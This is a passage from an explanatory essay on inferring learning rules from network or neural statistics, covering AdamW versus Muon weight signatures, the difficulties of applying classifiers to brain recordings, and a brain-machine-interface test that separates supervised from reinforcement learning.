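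Recent forward experiments suggest that AdamW and Muon would be distinguishable under some conditions. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that models pre-trained with AdamW had different weights from those pre-trained with Muon and much sparser activations, especially at the inputs to layers. The paper's explanation is that each optimiser limits the size of its updates by a different measure, which restrains the activations in different ways. Its main finding was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights with the optimiser used in pre-training made the model forget less, which is a practical reason to identify the optimiser of a public model.

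The 24 statistics in the 2020 experiment did not include sparsity, the participation ratio or the max-to-median ratio, all of which would be natural candidates for a new classifier. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) tracks another candidate, the exponent that describes the tail of each layer's weight spectrum, over whole runs with AdamW and Muon. The comparison uses only a three-layer network and handwritten digits, so it does not test varied architectures. A useful repetition would need to vary the learning rate within each optimiser and hold out whole families of models for testing.

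### From simulated to biological recordings

This problem is harder with brain recordings, because the brain's actual learning rule may not be among the classifier's candidates. Reviewers objected that Nayebi and colleagues' experiment left out purely Hebbian rules and rules that try random changes and keep the helpful ones. The researchers replied that such rules learn too slowly, or fail to learn, in large networks, and that information alignment includes a Hebbian part. That is a good reason to leave them out of a simulation, but a brain could use a rule that works badly in a ResNet. One reviewer also thought it would be more useful to distinguish supervised from reinforcement learning than to distinguish variants of supervised learning.

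The networks in the published experiment also differ from brains in structure and history. They all pass signals only forward, while neurons in the cortex also form loops. The researchers said in their reply that smaller tests with recurrent networks, which the paper does not report, led to the same conclusions. The published networks started from random weights and learned to recognise natural images. An adult animal can already do this, so an experimenter would need to teach it a new task, and the statistics might look different when learning starts from a brain that already works well.

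Measurements of real neurons also differ from those of artificial units. A forest trained on artificial networks has thresholds in units of artificial activation, which have no fixed relation to firing rates. The simulated noise was also independent for each unit, so it largely cancels in an average. If 300 neurons each have independent noise with a level of 1, their average has a noise level of about 0.06. If the noise in every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, as it might when an animal's alertness changes, the average has a noise level of 0.32, and recording more neurons would hardly reduce it.

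Choosing an experiment in which the rules make different predictions can avoid some of these problems. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) proposes using devices that convert the activity of recorded neurons into cursor movement. The experimenter sets the conversion formula, and so knows exactly how each neuron affects the outcome.

Supervised learning requires the brain to estimate how each neuron's activity affects the output, and this estimate will be imperfect. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the estimate because it tries variations in activity and strengthens those that bring reward, so its changes follow the true effects on average. The test subtracts each neuron's average activity in early trials from its average in late trials, then correlates these changes, across neurons, with the changes each theory predicts.

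Suppose three neurons affect the cursor with strengths of 1, 1 and −2, but the brain's estimate is 1, −2 and 1. If their activity changes by 0.9, 1.2 and −2.1 during learning, these changes have a correlation of 0.997 with the true strengths and −0.57 with the estimate, so the recordings would favour reinforcement learning.

In simulations with a simple linear network, the method identified the right kind of learning whenever the brain's estimate differed enough from the true effects. If the estimate is nearly perfect, both theories predict the same changes and the test can't distinguish them. The experimenter also has to guess the brain's estimate. But the method needs no library of trained networks, and it uses the direction in which each neuron's activity changes, which is lost in a layer's mean or norm.
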